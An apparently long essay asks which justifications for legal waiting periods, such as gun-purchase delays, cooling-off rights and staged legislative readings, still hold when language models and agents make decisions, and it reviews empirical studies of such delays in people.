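# Which reasons for slow, deliberate decision-making still apply when a machine decides

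## Rules that make people wait, and the machines that now decide

Many laws impose a forced delay, a minimum time between proposing a decision and its taking final effect. A handgun buyer waits some days, a homeowner can cancel a contract for a new roof until midnight on the third business day, and a parliament considers a bill several times before it becomes law. Defenders of forced delays usually give four reasons for them: strong emotion passes, someone finds the errors, new information arrives, and the people affected have time to learn of the decision and object. All four reasons originally concerned decisions made by people. AI systems now make some of those decisions, and they use time so differently that some of these reasons may be poor grounds for making them wait.

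### Three kinds of forced delay

The Brady Act, a US federal law, imposed a waiting period before handgun sales from 1994 to 1998. A licensed dealer had to send the buyer's details to the local chief of police or sheriff and then hold the gun for five business days. The dealer could hand it over sooner if the police reported no legal bar to the sale, or if they certified that the buyer needed a gun because of a threat to someone's life. The wait mainly gave the police time for a background check, and it ended when a computerised check took over. California's ten-day wait, by contrast, runs its full length even if the check clears on the first day, so the background check cannot be the reason for the remaining days, whatever effect they have on deaths.

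A cooling-off period comes after an act and lets a person easily undo it until the period ends. People also use the term for the wait before getting a handgun. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule, which covers sales made at a buyer's home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. The buyer can cancel for a full refund, without giving a reason, until midnight of the third business day after the sale. Saturdays count as business days, so a buyer can cancel a Friday sale until midnight on Tuesday. The seller must tell the buyer about this right at the time of sale and provide two copies of a cancellation form. If the buyer cancels, the seller has ten days to return the money. The rule doesn't cover home sales under $25, sales under $130 at temporary locations, or sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone.

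The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 covers much of what the American rule omits. It gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance or away from the trader's premises, again without a reason, and for goods the period starts on delivery. The preamble justifies this right on the grounds that a doorstep buyer may have agreed under surprise or psychological pressure and that an online buyer has not seen the goods. The 14 days therefore serve two largely unrelated purposes, giving the doorstep buyer time away from the salesman and the online buyer a chance to inspect the goods.

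The reason for a cooling-off period can also change while the period stays in place. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that this happened over the twentieth century. Intellectuals advising government agencies replaced the consumer-protection arguments that had first produced these periods with arguments from behavioural science about biases in how people choose. Meanwhile, other measures, such as disclosure documents and compulsory advice, had dealt with the original problems more effectively. If Atwell is right, the survival of a forced delay is weak evidence that its original justification still holds, even when people make the decisions.

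Legislatures slow their decisions by considering a bill in stages. Each stage can loosely be called a reading, though Westminster uses that name for only three of its five. The UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), written for the officials who steer bills through Parliament, sets out the House of Commons stages and the usual gaps between them.

| Commons stage | What happens | What members may change | Usual wait beforehand |
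|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | A clerk reads out the short title; no debate | Nothing | None |
| Second reading | Debate on the bill's general principles | Nothing in the text; the House lets the bill proceed or stops it | Two weekends after publication |
| Committee | Clause-by-clause examination, in most cases after hearing experts and interest groups | The text of any clause, by amendment | Can usually begin the week after second reading |
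| Report | The whole House debates the amendments selected for it | The text again, usually for the last time in the Commons | About a week, sometimes less |
| Third reading | The House considers the amended bill as a whole | Purely verbal slips, and those very rarely | Normally none |

Members first decide whether they want a bill of this kind at all, then make most of the changes to its wording, and finally vote on a text they can barely change.

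The House of Lords takes bills through the same five stages, with firmer gaps between them. According to the UK Parliament's *Public bills*, a chapter of the Lords' procedural guide, no two stages may fall on the same day unless a committee of the whole House has left the bill unamended. The recommended minimum is two weekends before second reading, 14 days before committee, another 14 before report if the bill is long and complex, and three clear sitting days before third reading. These gaps add up to about six weeks, not counting the days of debate. When the government goes faster, the bill is normally marked in the House's published list of business to give notice. The Lords does allow amendments at third reading, but only to tidy the drafting, clear up remaining uncertainties or keep ministers' earlier promises, and nobody may reopen an issue that the House has fully debated and decided.

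In practice a bill can take much longer than these minimums. The UK Parliament's record for one recent bill lists its first reading on 12 February 2026, its second on 2 March, the start of committee on 18 March and report stage on 2 September. That is more than six months after first reading, and the bill still had to go through the Lords. Some of that time goes on scrutiny and some, presumably, on waiting for a place in a crowded timetable. The public can also use the time between stages.

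Thomas Jefferson proposed a blunter rule in a postscript to his letter to James Madison of 20 December 1787, written from Paris after he had read the draft US Constitution. He called the instability of American laws "really an immense evil" and wanted a fixed year between a bill's engrossing, meaning the preparation of its final text, and its passage. The legislature would then vote on the bill "without changing a word", and going faster would take two thirds of both houses instead of a bare majority. Members of Parliament can repair a fault that they find between the Westminster stages. Under Jefferson's plan, legislators who found a fault in month three could only vote the whole bill down nine months later, or begin again.

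The law professor Josh Blackman also proposed the idea, apparently before he knew of Jefferson's version. Blackman (2013), in *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*, reasons that if people need time to cool off before they buy a gun, legislatures need it before they rush through a law. He would bar any vote on a new bill for some months but let an emergency law pass at once, provided it expired quickly unless a supermajority kept renewing it. Jefferson would have required a supermajority to pass the hasty law in the first place.

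Nearly all of these rules make exceptions for emergencies. The Brady Act had one for threats to life, the FTC's rule excludes purchases needed to meet an emergency, and the Lords may take a bill through every stage in one day on "occasions of grave national emergency". The people who wrote the rules evidently thought that waiting sometimes does more harm than good.

### How a language model decides

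Most of the AI systems that now make decisions in business, software and government are language models. A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its context is all the text it has to work from: the instructions of the company that deployed it, the user's request, any attached documents, and whatever the model has already produced. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

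Such a system's decision is some stretch of those tokens, for instance the word "approve" at the end of a loan assessment. Developers now train the leading models to reason before they answer, often in thousands of tokens of working notes where the model tries an approach, checks a figure or starts over. The notes join the context, so later tokens can build on them. When people say a model thinks for longer, they ordinarily mean that it generates more tokens before it reaches a decision.

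The model does no computation between rounds. The numbers inside it were set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Anything it carries from one round to the next could be computed again from the context. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations, but the model receives them as more text.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, often without asking a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, builds its test agents by combining a model with a "scaffold", software that supplies the tools and runs the model in a loop. For an agent that handles refunds for a shop, the context begins with the shop's policy and a customer's email. The model produces a request to look up the order, the scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the context,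 and the model produces its next request, which may be for a payment that goes out with nobody watching. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message or reaches a limit.

Agents can now carry out long pieces of work this way. METR measures this ability by time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes successfully half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that proposed the measure, put it at around 110 minutes for o3, one of the best models of that year. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models in AI research were also getting harder to measure.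 METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions, and in its original tests METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Still, even a task that takes a skilled person two hours contains many small decisions, and an agent can make all of them without a person in between.

### Elapsed time and computation

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not the time the agent spends on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They look up fewer things and often write a program in one go, where a person would write, test and rewrite. METR gives no exact times because these vary greatly with the company running the model and the agent's set-up.

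The same work can take a machine more or less time, so we should distinguish elapsed time from computation. Elapsed time is time on the clock, whether or not anyone thinks or learns anything while it passes. Computation is the work a machine does to reach a decision, which for language models we can measure in tokens of reasoning. Suppose a model produces 30,000 tokens of reasoning about a contract. This takes five minutes on hardware that generates 100 tokens a second, and ten minutes on hardware half as fast. If the tokens are the same, the decision is too, so the extra five minutes add nothing to it. If the operator instead runs ten copies of the model side by side and compares their answers, they use ten times the computation in about the same elapsed time.

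People cannot compress days of thinking into a minute. Someone with three days to reconsider buying a roof could spend that time thinking about it, and she also sleeps, talks to a neighbour and gets away from the salesman. Nobody makes her think about the roof, but some thought tends to come with the wait, and a legislator has hardly any way to encourage that thought except by requiring a delay.

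Making a machine wait does not make it think more. An operator can pause an agent for three days before it makes a payment, but if the context is the same when it resumes, the model computes the same probabilities for its next token as it would have on the first day. The pause can still matter because the world may change in the meantime. An agent that checks the account again may find that the customer has written to withdraw the claim, and even a new date stamp in the context could make some difference. But the pause affects the decision only through new information that enters the context. A regulator who wanted more thought from the machine would have to require it directly, for example as a minimum amount of reasoning or a second check by another model, and either might take only minutes.

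### What time pressure means for a machine

Hurry becomes ambiguous in the same way. A student with ten minutes left in an exam has little room for thought, has just heard the invigilator announce the time, and will lose the marks for whatever she has not written when the bell goes. These pressures reach her together. A machine can face any one of them without the others, and "time pressure" accordingly has three meanings:

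- A cap on computation, where the operator limits how many tokens the model may produce before it must answer. Example: a bank allows a model 200 tokens of reasoning for each loan application.
- Being told to hurry, where the context contains urgent words but the model may reason for as long as before. Example: a user adds "I need this in two minutes" to a request and changes nothing else.
- A world that moves on while the model computes, so that a good answer may come too late. Example: an agent works out how many shares to buy while the price climbs.

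The remedies also differ. Faster hardware helps the agent that is buying shares but not the bank's model, which would use up its 200 tokens sooner and give the same answer. Deleting the urgent sentence removes the second kind of pressure entirely. Testers need to know which kind they have applied, as METR's procedure shows. Its agents work under both a token limit and a time limit, and staff then check whether the model had enough tokens, because running out of them could be mistaken for a lack of ability. Similarly, an experimenter who adds only urgent wording to a prompt learns how a model responds to that wording, but very little about what it would do with less room to reason or while a price is moving.

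## Four reasons for waiting, and how to test whether each applies to a machine

The four usual reasons for forcing a delay each involve a different way a quick decision can go wrong and a different process by which waiting fixes it.

| Reason | Defect in the quick decision | What cures it | Whose time the cure takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The decider is in a passing state, such as anger, and would choose differently once it had gone | The state fades | The decider's, though she need do nothing with it |
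| Error | The decision contains a mistake that someone could find from material already at hand | Someone checks | The working time of the decider or a checker |
| Information | A fact that would change the decision is not yet available | The fact arrives | However long the event, test or message takes |
| Legitimacy | People bound by the decision have had no chance to learn of it and object | They find out, respond and get a hearing | That of the people affected, and of whoever hears them |

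Of the four reasons for waiting, letting emotions fade is the least demanding, because the delay doesn't have to inform or persuade anybody. Elster, in *Explaining social behavior*, argues that emotions tend to have a short half-life, so any obstacle to acting at once could be a remedy. Elster adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the means, but public authorities do require people to wait before some important decisions.

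Finding errors takes work, and there may not be enough time to do it. Volokh's *A read-the-bill rule for Congress* describes how the US House of Representatives passed a climate bill by 219 votes to 212 on Friday 26 June 2009. Party leaders had replaced its 1,000-page text with a different 1,200-page one on Monday evening, then added 300 pages of amendments at 3 a.m. on Friday. No complete copy of the bill existed when members voted, and the clerk's office had to put the draft and the amendments side by side. Even a member who read all 1,500 pages that day would have had no time to work out how they fitted with existing law.

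Waiting to avoid error is different from waiting for information. If a perfect reader with unlimited time to think could not have got the decision right on the first day, what was missing was information. A government that builds a sea wall early may make it too high or too low, or discover afterwards that it needed no wall, and rereading the plans would not have prevented this. Fagan and Khan use this example in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* and say that the government loses option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until it knows more. Waiting also has drawbacks in their model, because the flood may come first and residents who expect the wall to come too late will take fewer precautions of their own. Judges face a similar choice. The US Supreme Court sometimes declines to change a rule when a new scientific argument appears, then later changes it because of that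 same argument. Allensworth, in *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty*, defends this delay as a way of deciding better. It presumably gives other scientists a chance to confirm the finding or discard it.

A decision is legitimate if the people bound by it have reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. A correct decision can lack legitimacy. It is mainly people other than the decider who need time for a decision to become legitimate, and constitutions differ in how far they provide for them. Albert (2016), in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*, calls a minimum period for considering an amendment a "deliberation floor". Italy's constitution requires each house to debate an amendment twice, at least three months apart, which gives legislators time. South Korea's requires the president to put a proposed amendment before the public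 for at least 20 days. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, an election must come between proposing an amendment and ratifying it, so voters can replace the people who will make the final decision.

### Bad deliberation and conflicts of interest

Legal scholars tend to give fewer reasons for waiting. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) study constitutional and legislative restrictions on the timing of laws and regulations, which they call "timing rules". When a law takes effect determines when its costs and benefits arise, and therefore which private groups, citizens and officials gain from it. Gersen and Posner argue that timing rules do and should serve two functions. One is to "mitigate deliberative pathologies", the ways in which a group thinks badly together. The other is to reduce agency problems, the conflicts of interest that arise when some people act on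 behalf of others, both inside the legislature and between the legislature and the public.

Vermeule (2003), in *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure*, had already attributed much the same two aims to the rules that govern Congress, and his discussion of three-reading rules shows how the deliberative function can fail. Jeremy Bentham had defended these rules as a way for a calm legislature to bind itself against its own future passions, short-sightedness and herd behaviour, and he thought Parliament could always suspend them in an emergency. Vermeule replies that a legislature in a frenzy will suspend them too, unless the constitution or a supermajority requirement prevents it. The US House now allows all three readings on a single day. But a rule that is hard to suspend also produces more of what Vermeule calls false negatives, occasions when a legislature should have acted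 quickly and didn't.

Emotion, error and information all belong to the deliberative function, since Vermeule wants deliberation to be well informed and free of cognitive distortion. Legitimacy belongs mostly on the agency side. If legislators slip a favour for a donor into a bill, a month's notice gives voters a chance to spot it and complain. But legitimacy doesn't fit there entirely, because even an honest legislature with no conflict of interest may owe people notice of a law that will bind them.

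A delay can also reduce conflicts of interest even if nobody learns anything or objects while it lasts. Fagan and Levmore (2017), in *Legislative sunrises*, give the example of an agreement to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election. Neither party knows which president will fill the posts, so both have more reason to consider how many judges the courts need. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015), in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, expect similar impartiality when constitutional amendments take effect only after many years, though they think such amendments make constitutional lawmaking harder to reconcile with majority rule. This kind of delay works by changing what legislators expect when they vote. It would do little about the conflicts of interest around a machine, since a shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds profits whether the refusals take effect today or next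 month.

### One night in Athens

An Athenian decision from 427 BC helps distinguish the four reasons. Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, had revolted against Athens during the war with Sparta and surrendered to the Athenian general Paches after a blockade. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that the Athenian assembly, "in the fury of the moment", voted to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children. A galley left with the order for Paches. The next day many Athenians regretted the vote. The Mytilenean ambassadors in Athens noticed this and, with their Athenian supporters, got the authorities to put the question to the assembly again. Cleon, who had carried the original motion, defended it. Diodotus opposed it, as he had the day before, and narrowly won the show of hands.

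No rule had made the Athenians wait, and the order was already at sea. A second galley set out about a day and a night behind the first. The ambassadors supplied wine and barley-cakes and promised the crew a great reward, and the men ate as they rowed and slept in turns. They met no headwind, and the first crew was in no hurry to deliver such an order. Paches had just read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived. Even so, on Cleon's motion, the Athenians executed more than a thousand men whom Paches had picked out as leaders of the revolt.

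The night's clearest effect was on anger. Cleon complained that delay favours the guilty, because the victim then proceeds against the offender "with the edge of his anger blunted", and he urged the assembly to recall how they had felt when they were in danger. Diodotus called haste and passion the two things most opposed to good counsel. Both men thought that waiting cools people down, but they disagreed about whether people then judge better. Cleon believed that vengeance fits the wrong best when it follows closely, and that by the second day pity was leading the Athenians astray. The emotional reason for waiting therefore depends on the later choice being better, not just calmer, and its defenders often leave out this premise.

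Diodotus also tried to correct an error. He set aside the question of guilt and argued from consequences. If the Athenians killed everyone after a surrender, the next city to revolt would hold out to the end, since surrendering early would gain it nothing. Athens would then pay for a longer siege and win a ruined town that yielded no revenue. The common people of Mytilene, he said, had given up the town as soon as they got weapons, and killing them would push the common people of other cities to side with the rebels. Anyone in Athens could have worked this out on the first day. Diodotus had spoken that day too. Thucydides doesn't report what he argued, but Diodotus may have made the same points to people too angry to weigh them.

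No new information seems to have reached Athens overnight, though the speakers disputed whether the common people of Mytilene had joined the revolt by choice, as Cleon insisted. The Athenians could have sent someone to Lesbos to find out. The year before, a man carrying a warning from Athens had reached Mytilene on the third day, so an inquiry would have taken most of a week.

As for legitimacy, the ambassadors used the time to press for another vote, which was the closest anyone affected by the decision came to objecting. Most of the condemned men were in Lesbos and knew nothing about the decision. The ambassadors acted only after they saw that the mood had changed, so even this objection depended on the anger having cooled.

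### The assembly replaced by a machine

Suppose the Athenians had left the decision to a language model that had reports of the revolt and their general instructions in its context, and a tool for sending orders. If furious wording in the reports had pushed the model towards a massacre, waiting overnight would not help, because the same wording would still be there in the morning. An operator could remove it at once and ask for a fresh decision. The model might also overlook what the next rebellious city would learn from a massacre. A second model, told to argue Diodotus's side, could raise that point within minutes.

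The rest of the delay would still be useful. Someone would still have to find out what the common people of Mytilene had done, which would take days by ship. The ambassadors would still need the night to hear of the decision and prepare an objection, because a faster decider wouldn't speed up either. They would also need an official with the power to reopen the decision. And if the model sent its order electronically, there would be no slow ship to overtake, so someone would have to build in a delay to replace the sea crossing.

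We can turn this exercise into three questions to ask about each reason:

1. Does the machine, or its decision, have the defect?
2. Does elapsed time cure the defect, or does something else that usually comes with time?
3. Can we get that something faster?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the reason doesn't justify making that machine wait. For emotion and error, the answer depends on evidence about the particular system, since a model may not share common human defects and may have others of its own. For information and legitimacy, the defect lies largely outside the decider. Neither a person nor a machine can use a laboratory result that doesn't exist yet, and a tenant who has heard nothing about her eviction is equally uninformed whether a person or a machine ordered it.

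Waiting helps only through some process that happens during the wait. When people are deciding, Question 2 can seem pedantic, because anger fades with little help and the wait and the process are hard to separate in practice. But a paused model computes nothing, so anyone who wants the pause has to say what will happen during it, and where.

The length of the wait depends on the answer to question 3. If a second model can check a decision in two minutes, a regulator can require that check and drop the two-week wait that human checkers needed. But if the wait is for a payment that will not clear until Thursday, more computation will not shorten it.

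### Rules that serve several reasons at once

One objection is that few rules rest on a single reason. The gaps between the stages of a bill let tempers settle, give officials time to find drafting faults and let the public write in. Someone can admit that one reason fails for machines and still defend the rule on the others.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the wait should stay as long as it is. When several processes run at the same time, the wait only needs to last as long as the slowest one. Suppose a benefits office needs ten days to check a decision to stop someone's payments, and the claimant needs 21 days to receive the letter, take advice and reply. If both can start at the same time, a wait of 21 days is enough. If a machine then does the check in two minutes, the wait should still be 21 days. But if the check had taken 21 days and the claimant had needed only ten,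 the machine would have justified cutting the wait to ten days. Sometimes one process has to finish before another starts, such as when the claimant can't reply until the office has settled its reasons. In that case the times add up, and a faster check shortens the total wait.

When a reason for waiting no longer applies, what the rule must require besides the wait can also change. A wait meant to let anger fade works even if nobody is told about it, but if legitimacy is the only reason left, a wait of the same length is useless unless someone tells the people affected and someone with authority reads their replies.

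A fixed waiting period is also easy to enforce. A clerk can confirm that three days have passed, but not that a legislator has calmed down or thought about the bill. After Republicans won the House in 2010, they changed its rules so that a bill must be available to members and the public for three days before a vote. The rule doesn't make anyone read the bill. Volokh thinks members should read it, but he proposes a norm rather than a legal requirement. Machines weaken this argument for waiting, because an operator can record how many tokens of reasoning a model used and whether a second model examined the result, and a regulator can inspect the record. The record wouldn't prove that the reasoning was good, but it would be better evidence of deliberation than the fact that three days had passed.

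A plain wait may also expose undiagnosed defects, provided that someone is looking for them. A regulator who doesn't yet know how a new system fails therefore has some reason to keep a delay that she can't fully justify, at least where it does little harm. The false negatives that worried Vermeule are a strong reason against delay when people are waiting for a medicine or a flood warning.

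## Emotion in people: what waiting periods achieve

People in a strong emotional state tend to overestimate how long their present wishes will last. The economist George Loewenstein describes this as a gap between "hot" states, such as anger, craving or despair, and "cold" ones. Calm people also misjudge, underestimating how strongly they will feel when someone next provokes them. This may be another reason why, as Elster noted, people rarely impose delays on themselves, since they would have to do it while calm, when they see little need for it.

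A brief hot state can still do harm. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) cites David Card and Gordon Dahl's finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local American football team unexpectedly loses.

Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin turned this gap, in both directions, into a model of what they call projection bias. In its simplest form, a person's forecast of how much she will value something is a weighted average of how much she really will value it and how much she values it now:

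forecast = (1 − α) × actual later value + α × present value

The number α measures the bias, from 0 for someone who forecasts correctly to 1 for someone who thinks she will always feel as she does today. Suppose a woman's marriage is worth 10 to her in an ordinary month and −20 during a bad quarrel, and living alone would be worth 0. If her α is 0.4, she forecasts during the quarrel that the marriage will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she files for divorce. After the quarrel, the same formula gives 10 and she stays. Her α hasn't changed, and she needn't have learned anything about her husband or even thought about him. Elapsed time alone can be enough because, once her feelings have returned to normal, projecting them into the future does no harm.

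### Other reasons people don't go ahead

When a law makes people wait and fewer of them go ahead, calming down is only one possible explanation. A man who wanted a gun may have used the time to think, or decided that it wasn't worth a second trip to the shop. The person he meant to shoot may have left town, or his sister may have noticed his mood and taken him to a doctor. Luca and colleagues suggest that, besides letting emotions pass, a delay could outlast the opportunity for violence and deter buyers whose bad motives are temporary.

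A legislator who wants fewer deaths may not care which of these happened, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the rule to another kind of decision-maker, because having to make a second trip to the shop also deters calm buyers.

### Handgun waiting periods

Luca and colleagues collected every change in US states' handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states over the same years, adjusting for background-check laws, income, alcohol consumption and other factors. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state, and 7–11% fewer gun suicides. The homicide result held in every version of the analysis, but the suicide result did not hold when they accounted for each state's own long-term trend.

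They also used the Brady Act as a natural experiment. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because the federal law required one, so their legislators had not adopted it in response to local violence. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by 6%. Killings by other means didn't change significantly, so people apparently did not switch weapons.

Other researchers disagree about which deaths a wait prevents. A University of Alabama at Birmingham news release, *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, describes an analysis of 1990 to 2013 that found substantially fewer gun suicides but no effect on homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates only 2% fewer gun suicides and 1% fewer gun homicides from the fifth year of a law. The uncertainty is wide, but even the largest fall in homicides within the 95%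 range, 13%, is smaller than the 17% that Luca and colleagues found. An earlier review by the research organisation RAND, *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides.

Waiting periods, then, probably prevent some deaths. It is harder to establish whether they do so by letting emotions fade, since death records don't show who calmed down. *Impulse purchases, gun ownership, and homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) provides more direct evidence from sales. Demand for guns surged across the United States for six months from late 2012, and handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchase. A delay of a few days would barely reduce sales over six months if everyone came back, so some people must have given up or never tried to buy. Homicide rates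 in those states were about 2% lower than elsewhere, mostly because of fewer impulsive assaults. Still, the impulse to buy a gun and the impulse to attack someone could be months apart. A man who lost interest in buying a gun in January would not have had one during a quarrel in March, but the wait would have done nothing to calm him in that quarrel.

Researchers have used age to study whether waiting periods prevent impulsive suicides, on the theory that young people act more impulsively. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, found that purchase delays cut gun suicides by 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34, with weaker effects at older ages, and took this as a sign of impulsiveness. But Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, found a 12% fall overall and a 40% fall among people over 55, and also concluded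 that the delay let crises pass. Age is a weak test of that explanation if opposite age patterns can both support it.

Some of Hadah and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile. They estimate that gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 people overall but by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, who make up most of the US population. When states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other means rose by 12.6% and gun suicides by only 4.5%, which suggests that something besides access to guns was changing. Each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides, as one would expect if crises fade gradually, but it also makes buying a gun more trouble and gives relatives and doctors more time to step in.

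ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that Arnold and Priestley (2025) found about 5% fewer gun suicides with waiting periods, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. This supports the idea that quick access to a gun is dangerous, but it doesn't establish what happens to people who can't get one. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015, but *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) shows that the state's handgun suicide rate had already been rising relative to the eight states that kept their waiting periods.

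### Divorce in South Korea and the United States

South Korea offers a better test because we can compare how many couples asked for a divorce with how many went through with it. Until 2005, a couple who agreed to divorce could complete it within hours of filing, or by the next day at the latest. The Seoul family court introduced a one-week wait that March, and most other courts followed over the next three years. In June 2008, a national law set the wait at three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else. Lee (2010) used the different starting dates to compare 54 courts in *Projection Bias in Divorce*, an early version of an article published in 2013.

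If the wait worked by making divorce more trouble, fewer couples should have filed, because they knew about the wait in advance. If it worked by correcting projection bias, just as many couples should have filed, since knowing about a wait does not calm anyone, but fewer should have finished. Lee found no significant change in filings after courts adopted the wait, while completed divorces fell by about 4.7%. Filings did rise by about 4% in the two months before a court's wait began, so the trouble mattered to some couples.

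Filing figures can't separate emotion from information, because a couple who learned during the wait that they were better off together would also file and then drop out. Lee therefore compared months of the year, reasoning that people are more irritable in the heat but learn about their marriages at the same rate all year. The wait had its largest effect in August and no significant effect from November to March. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the estimated effect was larger in October, when the weather is mild, than in July. Lee's method also can't rule out that some couples dropped out because they hadn't realised how tiresome the wait would be.

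Many couples also took free counselling. Courts commonly cut the wait from three weeks to one for those who did, and the court in Pohang waived its three-month wait for them. Counselling could therefore account for some of the 4.7%.

Another part of the fall was postponement. Divorces dropped most in the month a court introduced its waiting period, when many couples who had filed were still waiting. Lee's estimates imply a fall closer to 3% more than six months after the wait was introduced. The national law was associated with a 20% fall, but Lee's data end in December 2008, and a couple with children who filed in July could not have divorced before October.

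*How "Cooling Off" Periods Endanger The Vulnerable* (Mostow, 2025) surveyed the laws of all 50 US states and found that mandatory separation periods don't correlate with lower divorce rates or measurably produce reconciliation. These laws require couples to live apart before a no-fault divorce, for a year in North and South Carolina. They differ from the waiting periods after filing, which 35 states impose, according to Time. A comparison across states is weak evidence that a rule does nothing, because states differ in many other ways. But the result is what we would expect if the emotions behind hasty divorces fade in weeks, because most of a year's separation would then come after the couple had calmed down. Mostow adds that the rules may discourage couples from trying to reconcile, presumably because moving back in together can restart the required period.

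### Buyers who can cancel

If a handgun buyer calms down and changes his mind during a waiting period, he can just stay at home. A homeowner who changes her mind about a new roof during a cooling-off period has to do more than calm down, because the sale stands unless she cancels the contract.

Few buyers seem to use their right to cancel. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses that had to offer this right. Of the sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. Sellers who gave both kinds of notice in person were more than twice as likely to report that over 1% of their customers cancelled.

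Most buyers may have been happy with what they bought, but the gap between written and spoken notice suggests that some would have cancelled if they had known they could, unless the sellers who mentioned the right also differed in other ways. A right to cancel could also help buyers who never use it, because a salesman gains little by pressuring a customer who cancels the next day. Sovern doubts that cancellations are common enough to discourage pressure, even where sellers tell buyers about the right.

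### Delay in the ultimatum game

Laboratory experiments can rule out most of the other explanations for what waiting periods achieve. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers even though it costs them money, and anger at the unfairness is one explanation. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they had to answer at once, but 60–80% when they answered about ten minutes later.

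The offer doesn't expire during those ten minutes, and accepting it requires no second trip, so the experiment is better evidence than any comparison of states or courts that a delay changes the person. But the players may have used the time to think as well as to cool down, and a faster decider could do the thinking in less than ten minutes.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a much longer delay of 24 hours in a large internet experiment. The delay reduced rejections when players bargained over lottery tickets for big prizes, but not when they bargained over ordinary cash. If anger were the only reason to reject a low offer, it should have faded overnight and rejections should have fallen in both groups. Perhaps some people still think the next day that a low offer deserves punishment, and a longer wait would not change their minds.

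### When the emotional reason holds

The emotional reason for waiting applies only if the decider is in a state that distorts her choice and that state fades by itself.

To say that a state distorts a choice, we need a standard for good choices, and it is easy to use our own preferences as that standard. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, asked 2,702 Americans to make rules for someone playing a game with 25 boxes. Each box the player opens is worth $20, but one unknown box wipes out all the winnings. On average, the rule-makers thought a player should open 9.6 boxes, but they expected the average player to open about 12 if he had to choose at once and about 11 if he had to wait a day. When Grossmann let them impose the wait, 39% did, and having that option didn't make them relax their limits on the number of boxes.

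The experiment measured rule-makers' beliefs about delay, not its effect on players, and the game is calm. Still, it shows how easily someone could mistake caution for better judgment. A player who opens *k* boxes wins 20*k* × (25 − *k*)/25 dollars on average, which is highest at 12 or 13 boxes. The rule-makers therefore expected a day's wait to bring players closer to the rule-makers' own preference and slightly further from the highest average winnings. A player who dislikes risk might prefer 11 boxes anyway, but nothing in the game suggests that the 12-box player's judgment was distorted.

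An emotion may not fade while its cause remains. A woman who files to divorce a violent husband may be just as frightened three months later, because he is still dangerous. Her fear isn't distorting her choice either, so the waiting period neither calms her nor corrects her judgment. South Korea's law lets judges shorten or waive the wait in cases of domestic violence.

The same two conditions apply to functional emotions in language models, the internal patterns that represent emotion concepts and change what a model does. Even in people, whether an emotion fades by itself can depend on what the person keeps seeing. A tenant who passes her landlord's insulting notice every morning may be as angry on the tenth day as on the first, and she would probably cool down sooner if someone took it down.

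## Emotion-like states in language models, and whether time calms them

Researchers have found functional emotions in language models that sometimes make the models behave worse. These states probably don't fade with time alone, because a model recomputes them from the text in its context.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each token. Stories about fear produced a characteristic pattern of activations, which the researchers called the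 "afraid" vector, and they found a similar vector for every other word on the list. They could then measure how strongly each pattern was present at any point in a conversation.

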